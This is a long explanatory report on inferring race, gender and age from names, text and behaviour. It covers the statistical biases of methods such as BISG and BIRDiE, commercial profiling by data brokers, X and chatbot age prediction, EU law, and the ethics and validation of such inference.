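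BIRDiE assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. If the outcome is party, White voters called Smith must be as likely to be Democrats as their White neighbours called Thomas. McCartan and colleagues note that the assumption fails if people are treated differently because of their surnames, or if a racial category is too broad. "Asian", for example, covers people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin, whose surnames and incomes both differ. *ℓBISG* (2026), a paper on predicting race from lists of names, points out that BIRDiE also needs calibrated probabilities, so about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Black must be Black.

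Weighting relies on a different assumption, that among people with the same name in the same place, race makes no difference to the outcome. This is plausible when a manager sees only a name and address on a job application and so can react only to those, but it is implausible for voting, health or income.

### A test on 19,998 voters

Pipal and colleagues compared all three approaches on the North Carolina voters they had used to test race tools. The full sample of 19,998 included 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters, and 2,000 who had chosen another category. They linked each voter to a party registration and an age. Based on self-reported race, 73.3% of the Black voters and 20.4% of the White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points.

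The table gives the estimates from several methods, calculated from the errors the team published.

| Method | Black share of sample | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in average age (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 25.0% | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Hard labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7% | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
| Hard labels, pyethnicity | 22.2% | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
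| Hard labels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.4% | 18.5 points | 4.8 years |
| Weighting, pyethnicity | 24.7% | 20.6 points | 3.3 years |
| Weighting, BISG with surname only | 15.1% | 10.3 points | 0.5 years |
| BIRDiE, BISG with surname only | 15.4% | 55.8 points | 5.5 years |
| BIRDiE, BISG with surname and county | 22.3% | 54.1 points | 4.9 years |

Across all the tools, hard labels understated the registration gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. With pyethnicity, as in the example of the two names, weighting gave a more accurate head count than hard labels but a less accurate gap. BIRDiE's main estimates were within three points of the true gap, even with surnames alone, but its head counts were only as accurate as the probabilities it started from.

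BIRDiE can also misestimate the gap. When the team used it to estimate separate rates for each county from surnames alone, it understated the gap by 9 to 12 points, because a typical county had fewer than 80 voters in the sample. Pipal and colleagues suggest running several versions and treating a wide spread in their results as a warning.

Combining the language models' answers with the BISG probabilities raised the share of voters classified correctly from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but it did not improve the BIRDiE estimates. The language models and BISG both rely on the surname, so the combination counted the same evidence twice and produced overconfident probabilities.

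The figures describe race in one state, but the mixing of groups works the same way for gender. However, Pipal and colleagues point out that the remedy, BIRDiE, has no validated counterpart for gender. Building one on first names would mean assuming that women called Mildred and women called Madison do not differ on the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for any outcome that varies with age, because names go in and out of fashion.

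### When the missing labels are not random

Claude Haiku had the highest conditional accuracy on these voters but the largest error in the age gap between White and Black voters. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but the gap was 10.3 years based on Haiku's labels.

Wrong labels explain only a small part of the six extra years in the age gap between White and Black voters. Haiku left 67.5% of the White voters and 75.0% of the Black voters unlabelled. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so those it did label were younger than average. When Pipal and colleagues grouped only the labelled voters by self-reported race, the age gap was already about 8.7 years. Haiku's skipped voters therefore account for 4.4 of the six extra years, and its wrong labels account for the other 1.6.

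One possible reason is that distinctive first names are more common among younger Black voters, though the study did not test this. Weighting the labelled voters to restore the right racial mix would not help, because the missing voters differ from labelled voters of the same race.

Using pyethnicity to label the people Haiku left unlabeled brings them back into the analysis but adds pyethnicity's own mistakes. The combination cut the error in the age gap to about a tenth of a year, but it understated the registration gap by 26.2 points, compared with 19.1 points for Haiku alone.

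Missing labels distort the measured share of women if a tool recognises one gender's names more often. *A gender equality paradox in academic publishing* (2020), a study of journal authors in 31 countries, gives an example for Iran. If a tool labels 10 of 14 women and 10 of 16 men, half of the labelled authors are women, but the true share is 14 in 30, or 47%. The study therefore multiplied each country's counts by correction factors, here 14/10 for women and 16/10 for men. The factors were close to 1 for most countries but high for China and Taiwan, where each labelled author represented many unlabelled ones. This correction works only if the unlabelled names split between men and women in the proportions estimated from the tool's records.

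Other researchers leave out East Asian names. Wang and colleagues, who report an experiment on choosing scholars in *The Legibility Gap*, object that this makes the people whose gender the tools infer least accurately the least visible in studies of inequality. It also changes what a study measures, because a global figure for women in science that omits most Chinese authors mainly describes science outside China.

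### Married surnames and the gender gap in turnout

One published finding about gender changed considerably after such a correction. In 2022, the political scientists Katelyn Stauffer and Bernard Fraga compared how often registered women and men voted, within each racial group, across US congressional districts, using records in which a data company had guessed voters' race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) repeated the analysis with similar records for four of their six elections.

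Most married American women take their husband's surname, so a tool that relies on surnames often guesses the husband's race. Dasanaike checked this on more than 38 million voters in six states that record race. The standard method, with first names added, correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. About 13% of the Asian women shared a surname with a partner of another race. Using the earlier surnames in North Carolina's old voter files raised accuracy from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women who lived with a man of another race and shared his surname after changing theirs.

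Asian women with a White partner were also more likely to vote in 2024 (85.1%) than those with an Asian partner (75.1%). When a tool classifies many of the first group as White, its estimate of Asian women's turnout is too low. This pattern also breaks BIRDiE's assumption, because a surname such as Smith is associated with whether an Asian woman votes.

Using current surnames, BIRDiE estimated that turnout was 1.1 points higher among Asian women than among Asian men. Dasanaike then replaced women's married surnames with maiden names where middle names revealed them, and otherwise ignored any surname a woman shared with her partner. This raised the estimated gap to 4.2 points among Asian voters, and from 1.5 to 2.6 points among Latino voters. In the states that record race, the corrected gap among Asian voters was 3.8 points, compared with 3.7 points based on self-reported race.

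Stauffer and Fraga concluded that the gap is smallest among White voters, and the correction strengthens that conclusion. In the six states, however, ignoring married surnames made the estimate for Black voters less accurate, because their surnames help predict race.

The error was in race rather than gender, but it mainly affected women and so distorted a comparison of women and men. Tools that use surnames to infer gender, such as NamSor, could make similar errors. They might label a German woman called Andrea as a man if she takes an Italian husband's surname, because Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy.

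Dasanaike also shows that the bias depends on how many women have a husband's surname from another group, how much that surname lowers the tool's estimate that they belong to their own group, and how differently these women behave. If any of these is zero, the bias disappears. The predicted error in Asian women's Democratic share is 0.7 points in New York and 0.9 in California, but between 3.0 and 4.1 in Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia, where there are few Asian women and many of them have husbands of another race. Researchers depend most on inferred labels in those states because surveys reach few Asian women there.

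### Adding a small hand-checked sample

A more general correction is to check a random sample of the people being studied. *Gender differences in research areas and topics*, a 2018 study of American authors, used an early version of this method. The researchers drew 1,010 articles at random, looked up the first authors by hand, and found a gender for 891, of whom 63% were men. The name tool had labelled 509 of those 891 and got 16 wrong, so most of the correction was for people it had not labelled.

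Current methods, chiefly prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, apply the same idea to many kinds of estimate. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the share of women among 10,000 authors, and a tool labels 30.6% of them as women. The researcher picks 500 authors at random and asks them their gender. Of these, 202 are women (40.4%), but the tool had labelled only 154 as women (30.8%). The tool's estimate is 9.6 points too low for the sample, so the researcher adds 9.6 points to the 30.6% and gets 40.2%. This correction doesn't require knowing why the tool makes mistakes or borrowing its error rates from another study.

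Johansen and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920, whose gender was on record. They hid the gender and trained a simple model to guess it from names. The model was right 81% of the time. Nearly all the people it labelled as women were women, but it mistook 32.8% of the women for men.

| Method | Gap in log income | Women's income as a share of men's |
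|---|---|---|
| Recorded gender, everyone | −0.822 | 44% |
| Model's labels, everyone | −0.713 | 49% |
| Model's labels, corrected with 326 records | −0.814 | 44% |

The model's labels understated the gap by about 13%. When Johansen and colleagues corrected the estimate using the recorded gender of 326 randomly chosen taxpayers, the error almost vanished. The margin of error was also 36% narrower than with those 326 taxpayers alone, because the model's labels added information about the other 2,945.

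The tool's labels improve a corrected estimate more when they are more accurate. With error rates of 8% and 2% and 40% women, a corrected estimate from 500 checked people has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Without the tool, a researcher would have to check about 2,750 people to get the same precision. With error rates of 43% and 13%, the standard error is 2.2 points with or without the tool's labels, so for a simple count of women among Chinese authors, the researcher could report the hand-checked sample alone.

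According to *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026), researchers can correct prediction errors exactly if they choose the people to check at random and know how likely each person was to be chosen. Checking whoever is easiest to look up does not meet this condition, and using labels from another setting generally doesn't either. Johansen and colleagues allow such labels only if names and gender are related in the same way in both settings.

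Even a random sample cannot fix errors in the checking. In the 2018 study, the researchers left out the 12% of sampled authors whose gender they could not find. If women were harder to find than men, or if a photo or first name misled the checker, the corrected figure would contain that error. Asking people their gender avoids the guesswork, but only about one in seven of the scholars Lockhart and colleagues emailed replied.

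## What do the errors mean in commercial use?

Researchers can correct a total without knowing which labels are wrong, but companies act on individual labels. They use them to decide who sees an ad, who gets an offer or whose account loses adult features, so a wrong label affects a particular person. Companies rarely publish accuracy figures. In the available outside tests, the gender lists that advertisers buy were about as accurate as guessing, and the social network X assigned the wrong gender to about one in ten of the users surveyed.

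### Audience lists from data brokers

Data brokers record people's browsing, mostly through cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. They guess traits from this browsing, for example by treating visits to make-up sites as a sign that the user is a woman, and sell advertisers lists of cookies under names like "males 25–34".

*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested data brokers' audience lists in late 2016 by matching them with the cookies of survey panel members, who had stated their age and gender when they joined. On average, 42.3% of the people on a broker's list of "males" had said they were men. The share ranged from 25.7% to 62.7% across the 14 brokers.

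| List | Brokers | People on the list who had the trait | Internet users who have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 14 | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Men aged 25–54 | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | about 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | about 18% |

Neumann and colleagues conclude that the gender lists were worse than random selection, but the last column describes internet users in general, not the panel. If 60% of the panel were women, a random list would be 40% men, and the brokers would have done slightly better than chance. Eleven of the 14 brokers fell below 50%, which suggests a cause that affected them all, such as a panel with more women than men. Even so, an advertiser could learn very little about gender from the lists.

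Shared devices probably explain some of the errors. If a couple share a laptop, his browsing can put her on a list of men. The lists of men were right 51.4% of the time for panel members without children at home and 37.2% of the time for those with children. The most accurate broker, however, was right about 61% of the time for both groups.

*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a newer audit, used five field tests and 15 brokers to study how accuracy and coverage vary with socio-economic status. Coverage matters commercially because an advertiser who buys a broker's list does not reach people the broker has no profile for.

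### When targeting pays for itself

Advertisers usually buy lists through platforms whose software also chooses the websites where ads appear. In another test, Neumann and colleagues asked six of these platforms to show a charity's ads to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the ads reached such men, with platforms ranging from 40% to 72%. The average was more than twice the 26.5% expected without targeting, and far better than the brokers' lists achieved alone. The team could not determine why. The platforms may have chosen suitable websites, but the difference may also reflect a change in measurement, because a different company, Nielsen, checked these results.

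Targeting also costs money, so the next table combines the study's average prices with these hit rates, on the assumption that an ad shown to anyone outside the target group is worthless.

| Type of ad | Cost per 1,000 ads | Ads that reach men aged 25–54 | Cost per 1,000 ads that reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner, no targeting | $1.67 | 26.5% | $6.30 |
| Banner, targeted | $4.20 | 59% | $7.12 |
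| Video, no targeting | $11.98 | 26.5% | $45.21 |
| Video, targeted | $18.90 | 59% | $32.03 |

Targeting therefore paid for itself on video but not on banners. The case for targeting by gender alone is weaker because half of all users are men. A perfect list could at most double the share of ads that reach men, but targeting multiplied the price of a banner by 2.5. On video, a list of men would have to be about 79% accurate to break even, and the best broker's list reached 62.7%. Prices have since changed, but an advertiser can repeat the calculation with current ones.

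These errors directly cost the advertiser money. A person shown the wrong ad loses little if it is for shoes, but more if a discount or a job ad went only to people with the other label. People who miss an offer this way cannot tell that they missed it.

Companies can also buy guesses of a writer's gender based on text. The analysers that Jaiswal and colleagues audited were right only about half the time on English comments. One of their makers, Readable, counts Netflix, Adobe and NASA among its clients, though they may use its other writing tools instead. Market researchers who use such labels to compare men's and women's opinions of a product risk reporting differences that do not exist.

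### Gender labels on X

Social networks can infer gender from what people do as well as what they write. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 study of Facebook likes that predicted gender correctly about 60% of the time from one like, 70% from five and 93% from about 250. X, formerly Twitter, assigns a gender to users who have not given one, based on their profile and activity, and uses that gender to choose ads.

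In a pilot survey that Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues ran in May 2020, 109 Twitter users looked up the gender in their account settings, and it was wrong for 21 of them (19%). It was wrong for six of the 24 gay men and two of the 25 straight men, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance. The team also recruited people through its own Twitter contacts.

*User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence, from the team's larger survey in November 2023. Of about 720 respondents who said they had never given X their gender, 72 found a wrong one in their settings. Women were misgendered about twice as often as men (13% against 7%). These figures seem to group people by sex, because the rates fell to 8% and 4% when the team left out people who identify as neither men nor women.

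The errors were much more common among people whose gender expression did not match their sex. X had misgendered 34 (40%) of the 86 respondents the study counts as non-cisgender, compared with 6% of the rest. It had also misgendered 18% of people who were not straight, compared with 5% of straight people, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the team accounted for gender expression and sex.

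The true error rates may be higher, because people who have forgotten telling Twitter their gender see their own answer in the settings and count it as a correct guess. In the pilot, 61% of respondents did not know whether they had ever told Twitter their gender.

Respondents in the 2025 study also gave their views on whether Twitter should assume their gender. About a quarter were neutral, and 74% of the others were against it. Some called it an invasion of privacy, and many were surprised that it happened. One respondent whom Twitter had labelled male posted mainly about research and politics, and asked, "is twitter implying that these are male activities and not female?"

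People who had been misgendered objected more to being unable to remove the gender label. Their odds of giving a more favourable answer were 68% lower than other people's. Misgendering may not be the whole reason, because the comparison accounted for sex, sexual orientation and age but not for gender expression. People whose expression is unconventional may dislike such labels whether or not X guesses correctly.

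According to the 2021 paper, advertising can tolerate a high rate of classification errors because a campaign can work without being right about any particular user. X therefore has little commercial reason to correct individual labels, even though some users find them hurtful.

### Age prediction in chatbots and on social platforms

Inferred age can affect users more directly than inferred gender, because platforms switch off features for anyone they take to be a minor. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active and the age they gave (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). When the model is unsure, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, which cover subjects such as sexual role play and graphic violence. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed these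 users in a separate version of the product (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may consider the general topics a person discusses and can override a date of birth given at sign-up. It says age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would affect some 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

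The opposite error is mistaking adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many there are. Even a low error rate could affect many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose that, in a group of 100 teenagers and 900 adults, the system misses 12 of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would then restrict 88 teenagers and 45 adults, so about a third of the people it restricts would be adults. If OpenAI set the system to miss fewer teenagers, it would also restrict more adults.

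When OpenAI is uncertain of a user's age, it treats the user as a teenager, which shifts some of the burden of errors onto adults. Adults who are wrongly restricted can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company that deletes the images within seven days. Those who are unwilling to do this have to keep using the restricted version.

Other platforms make the same trade-off. YouTube runs an age estimation model on accounts regardless of the birth date the owner gave. Android Central's *YouTube's age verification system is back to calling adults kids* collects complaints from adults the system had flagged, which show that the error happens but not how often. Meta looks at posts about birthdays or school, a person's friends and their login times, according to *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder to know which*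 (Ortutay, 2026). Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states requires outside audits and sets goals for reducing the share of minors it mistakes for adults. Ortutay mentions no matching goal for adults mistaken for minors, so the settlement may push Meta to accept more of those errors.

Roblox, a gaming platform, estimates players' ages from a video selfie before it lets them chat with others. It says the estimate is accurate to within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. An error of that size hardly matters for a nine-year-old but can cause a 17-year-old to be classified as an adult. Ortutay also reports that some experts doubt such tools are reliable for women and for certain racial or ethnic groups.

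### Two fairness tests

A company can check whether its tool makes mistakes equally often for each group, or whether the tool's guess affects a person's treatment at all, and a tool can pass either test while failing the other.

Suppose a shop has 100 women and 100 men as customers, and its tool misgenders 20 of each, so the error rates are equal. The shop emails a discount to everyone labelled a woman, which reaches 80 women and 20 men. The shop could test for equal treatment by switching each customer's label and checking whether the outcome changes. It changes for all 200, so the shop fails. More accurate labels would get the discount to the 20 women who missed it because they were mislabelled, but not to the 80 men who missed it because they were labelled correctly.

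A second shop has the same customers, but its tool misgenders 30 of the women and five of the men. The shop sends everyone the discount and uses the labels only to count its customers, so it counts 75 women instead of 100. It fails the test of equal error rates but passes the test of equal treatment, because the errors don't affect who gets the discount.

A test for equal error rates covers only the groups a company compares, so comparing women with men will not reveal errors on non-binary customers.

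The same problem arises with languages. In this made-up example, a company accepts a tool if the error rates for women and men differ by no more than five percentage points:

| Customers who write in | Women misgendered | Men misgendered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 of 500 (10%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 2 points |
| Italian | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 points |
| Both languages together | 70 of 550 (12.7%) | 45 of 550 (8.2%) | 4.5 points |

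The tool passes in English and also passes for customers overall, because few write in Italian. The company would discover the failure only by testing Italian separately. Differences this large are realistic, since Genderize.io misgendered Chinese women about six times as often as women in general in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues.

Whether a wrong gender label leads to unequal treatment can also depend on the language. An English email can begin "Dear customer" whatever gender the software infers, but the equivalent French greeting is either *Cher client* or *Chère cliente*. Software with the same error rate in both languages would therefore visibly misgender customers in French but not in English.

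### What EU law covers

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It also lets people see the data a company holds about them and demand corrections. It defines profiling as the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, which is broad enough to include guessing gender for advertising. People can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must stop. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but ordinary ads rarely have such effects.

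The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them, so platforms face fewer restrictions when they process it, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues explain in the 2025 study. They add that it is unclear whether inferred data count as personal data. If not, the rights to see and correct personal data do not apply.

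Even where these rights apply, they are hard to use. People must first know that a label exists. The team needed five steps and a password to find it on X's website, and found no way to see it in the mobile app. Someone who asks for a correction may also have to reveal more about their gender to prove the label wrong. The EU's Digital Services Act helps a little. It requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems, and the largest platforms must also offer a version without profiling.

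Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that categorise people by using biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover gender or age, so a company may still infer them from faces.

The Act also treats biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Whether gender counts is debatable, because EU law protects people against sex discrimination but the Act's preamble refers to the GDPR's special categories, which don't include gender. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so companies should check which date is in force.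 A separate duty to tell people when a biometric categorisation system is being used on them was also due to start in August 2026.

These biometric rules do not apply to a tool that uses only names or the words people write, because those are not biometric data. A company that guesses gender from customers' emails therefore mainly has to follow the GDPR and discrimination law, while one that guesses it from profile photos may also have to follow the AI Act's biometric rules.

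## When is it justified to infer gender, and with what checks?

EU law leaves most gender inference from names and text to the judgement of researchers and companies, and scholars disagree about when it is acceptable. Whether it is justified depends mainly on how the labels will be used. Inference is hard to justify when the label will affect how someone is treated. It is easier to defend for estimating a group total, provided researchers check the tool against self-reported labels from the same population. Audits for discrimination are the hardest case, because auditors often cannot ask people their gender.

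### The case against assigning gender

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, objects to software that assigns gender from faces. Keyes read 58 research papers on the technology and found that 94.8% treated gender as two categories and 72.4% treated it as unchangeable. Another 12 papers used such software to study people, mostly on social networks, and none mentioned transgender people.

Keyes argues that even if every tool makes mistakes, errors concentrated on one group amount to discrimination, especially when that group is already misgendered in most other places. Developers could reduce these errors by adding transgender people to the training data, but Keyes argues that better accuracy would not solve the underlying problem. If people's own knowledge settles what gender they are, software that decides it without asking them is wrong in principle, even when its guess is right.

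This argument is convincing for systems that act on the guess. Keyes's examples include a door that alerts a guard when someone enters the "wrong" bathroom and a billboard that switches to dresses as a trans man walks past. Such systems can ask people their gender or do without it. For example, an advertiser usually wants to know what someone will buy, and the person's interests are better evidence of that. The argument is weaker against counts that never affect the people counted. Keyes opposes those too, because a tool with two labels makes it impossible to study transgender and non-binary people. Keyes recommends asking people, or relying on what they state in their profiles, such as pronouns or the word "enby" (slang for a non-binary person).

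*Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, which Keyes co-wrote, also questions the validity of inferring gender from names, meaning whether the method measures what researchers say it measures. A name reflects what parents chose and suggests how strangers will see its bearer, but either can differ from how that person identifies. One study of language-technology research used names to examine both who writes papers and who gets cited. Names suit the second purpose better, since people who cite a stranger may know only the name. Ambiguous names also bias the results, whether researchers give them the majority label or drop them. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* therefore accepts research on names themselves, or on how people perceive them, but rejects findings about real people's gender unless researchers have asked those people.

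The validity argument does not support quite so strict a rule. By that argument, researchers need self-reports from the population they study, but they can correct a total with a random sample of self-reports instead of asking everyone, as Johansen and colleagues showed with tax records. The remaining objection is ethical. The tool still labels people who never agreed to it, and no statistical method can resolve that.

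### The case for counting groups

Van Buskirk and colleagues accept that name-based tools misgender individuals, but weigh this against the inequalities the tools can reveal across populations, such as the underrepresentation of women in academic hiring. They do not claim to settle whether researchers should use the tools, but argue that any tool researchers do use should be transparent and not-for-profit, with open code and data, partly because commercial services exist to serve advertisers.

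Their method estimated that 73.2% of about 10,000 language-technology researchers were men, against 72.7% in the records. When they kept only common, strongly gendered names, the estimate rose to 74.5%, because 85% of the men had such names but only 78% of the women. An estimate of the overall share can therefore be very accurate, but dropping unclear names can make it less so, as *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* warns. The test is somewhat circular, however, because the people who compiled the records used lists of names to assign some of the gender labels.

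Critics can also reply that every total requires labelling individuals, and those labels may stay in use after the study ends. The records in this test come from a 2012 study that published a gender for each named researcher. Other teams still use the list, which misgenders some scientists and includes the former names of others. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the labels private. For *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), a study of search engines, a student labelled professors only when certainty was high and marked the rest as unknown. The team did not release the data.

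The best reply from defenders of gender inference is that asking everyone rarely works, as the low response to the survey by Lockhart and colleagues showed. A ban on all inference would therefore leave many inequalities unmeasured, including some that harm the people the ban is meant to protect.

Some researchers avoid the conflict by changing the question. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) studies whether papers by people with more strongly gendered first names get more citations, and makes no claim about the authors' gender. That removes the validity problem, but the results no longer directly measure how women fare. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) rejects predicting people's gender but accepts filling in gender for some measurements. It discusses experiments in which researchers send employers matching résumés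 under different names, which requires assuming which gender each name suggests. These experiments measure only the gender that a reader perceives from a written name, whereas an employer who meets the applicant has other cues.

### The case for auditing discrimination

A lender that wants to know whether it rejects women more often than men must know which applicants are women. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, but it also generally bars them from asking about either, with exceptions such as mortgages. The US digital-rights group CDT (2024) lists self-reports, observation and statistical inference as ways to fill this gap. It stresses that handling the data responsibly matters as much as measuring it well, because people have long misused such data against vulnerable communities.

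Only testing can show whether inferred labels are good enough for an audit, and the best tests concern race. Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Imperfect Inferences*, compared inferred race with the answers of Uber users who had agreed to share them, and the inferences reliably showed which groups fared worse. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, got a less reassuring result from 267,212 US pandemic loans to small businesses. They used several methods to estimate how often borrowers of each race got their loan from an online lender. One method overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40%, and another understated it by about 30%. Three methods, including the standard one, BISG, got the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers wrong.

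Accuracy in classifying individuals was also a poor guide to which method to use. NamePrism, which was built to guess nationality from names, was the worst at recognising Black borrowers, yet it gave the closest estimate of the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers. BIRDiE estimated the gaps among White, Black and Hispanic borrowers well but did worse on those involving Asian borrowers, probably because of the problem with broad categories that McCartan and colleagues pointed out.

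A gap found using inferred gender is therefore a reason to investigate further, but finding no gap is weak evidence of fairness. Auditors can fairly answer Keyes that a company with no gender labels cannot discover that it discriminates by gender. Keyes's best reply is that an audit with only two labels cannot detect discrimination against non-binary people, and that companies should ask customers their gender where the law allows.

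### Five recommendations applied to an election study

Lockhart and colleagues recommend five principles and leave researchers to judge which suit their data. Suppose a team wants to know who posts about a US election in English, Spanish and Chinese, on X and on Reddit.

1. **Refuse when inference is not justified.** Lockhart and colleagues point out that scholars rarely infer disability or sexuality from names, however useful that would be. Here the team should probably refuse on Reddit. Most users there have invented usernames, which leaves only their comments, and the text tools that Jaiswal and colleagues audited were close to guessing on those.
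2. **Match the method to the question.** Names and photos would suit a study of whether accounts that look female get more abuse. The sociologist Danya Lagos even used the mismatch between the gender a voice suggested and the gender people reported to study how misgendering relates to health. But "who posts" is a question about the posters themselves, so the team needs self-reports to check its labels.
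3. **Fit the tool to the population.** In one Indonesian regency, researchers could infer how religious families were from whether they chose Arabic, Indonesian or Javanese names, a method that would fail almost anywhere else. The election team needs someone who reads Chinese, because names in characters carry gender signals that Latin spellings lose. It should also analyse Spanish posts without translating them, to keep the gendered endings.
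4. **Use only groups for which the tool is accurate.** The team could report results for English and Spanish and leave out Chinese users with romanised names. It would then have to say that its findings do not describe Chinese-language posters. Keeping only clear names within a language is riskier, since that biased Van Buskirk and colleagues' total.
5. **Report only totals, and check them on the target population.** The team can estimate the share of women among Spanish-language posters on X. It should not use inferred gender to explain how individuals post, because the errors are related to traits such as ethnicity and disability.

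The last principle is stricter than necessary if the team has a random sample of self-reports, because the methods that correct a total can also correct a comparison between women and men. Without such a sample, the limit is sensible.

### A procedure for checking the labels

The team should draw a separate random sample from each of the six combinations of language and platform. One pooled sample would take less work, but it would consist mostly of English posts and could hide a failure in Chinese. Even six samples cover only the posts the team collected, so the team cannot use them to find out whom the search terms or language-detection software missed.

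Then it should ask the sampled people for their gender, offering "non-binary", a write-in answer and "prefer not to say". This step takes the most work. If one person in seven replies, as in Lockhart and colleagues' survey, getting 300 replies from each combination would take about 12,600 messages in total, and the platforms may block that many. Some replies will be unusable. Lockhart and colleagues discarded 16 hostile ones and thought there were so few because respondents were not anonymous. Reddit users usually are, so a survey there may get more. People who reply may also differ from those who do not, and no later step can fully correct for that. Self-descriptions in profiles are easier to collect, but they cover only people who choose to state their gender.

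On X, the team runs its tool on everyone who replied to the survey and reports coverage and error rates by group for each language. On Reddit, it uses the replies themselves as the estimate. This takes little work, but small groups remain a problem. If 150 women reply and the tool misgenders 20% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about six percentage points either way. If 1% of posters are non-binary, only about three of 300 replies will come from them. Three replies are enough to show that non-binary posters exist, but their true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. The non-binary figure should still come from the survey alone, because the tool cannot estimate it.

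The team should also keep the tool's probabilities and allow "unknown" as a result. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* reports that assigning race only above a probability threshold undercounts Black authors and overcounts White ones. But probabilities alone do not give accurate comparisons between groups, as the test on North Carolina voters showed. Lockhart and colleagues suggest separating names with little data from names with plenty of data but mixed use. Better records could help only with the first kind.

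Published studies often follow this advice only partly. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) looks up each name in two lists in turn and marks the gender as unknown if neither gives an answer. It also includes a warning that its labels are name-based classifications and do not record anyone's identity. However, it counts "mostly" women's names as women's, which discards the uncertainty recorded in the first list.

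The team should decide what would make it stop before looking at the results. Suppose the tool labels 38% of English-language posters on X as women, and 35% of Spanish-language posters. Among the 300 people who replied in each language, it undercounts women by two percentage points in English and five in Spanish. Correcting for these undercounts gives 40% for both languages, so the tool's errors produced the entire gap.

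The correction is uncertain. If the tool misgenders 8% of women and 2% of men in English, and 20% of women and 5% of men in Spanish, the margin of error on the corrected difference is about 4.4 points. The survey replies alone would give a margin of 7.8 points, so the tool adds information. A corrected difference of 12 points would be clear, but one of three points would not. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 1,450 replies in each language, which means sending more than 10,000 messages in each. A team that cannot collect that many replies should drop the comparison instead of publishing the uncorrected gap.

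None of these checks gives the people being labeled a say. The team can limit the harm by deleting the individual labels once it has the totals, but other researchers then cannot recheck its work.
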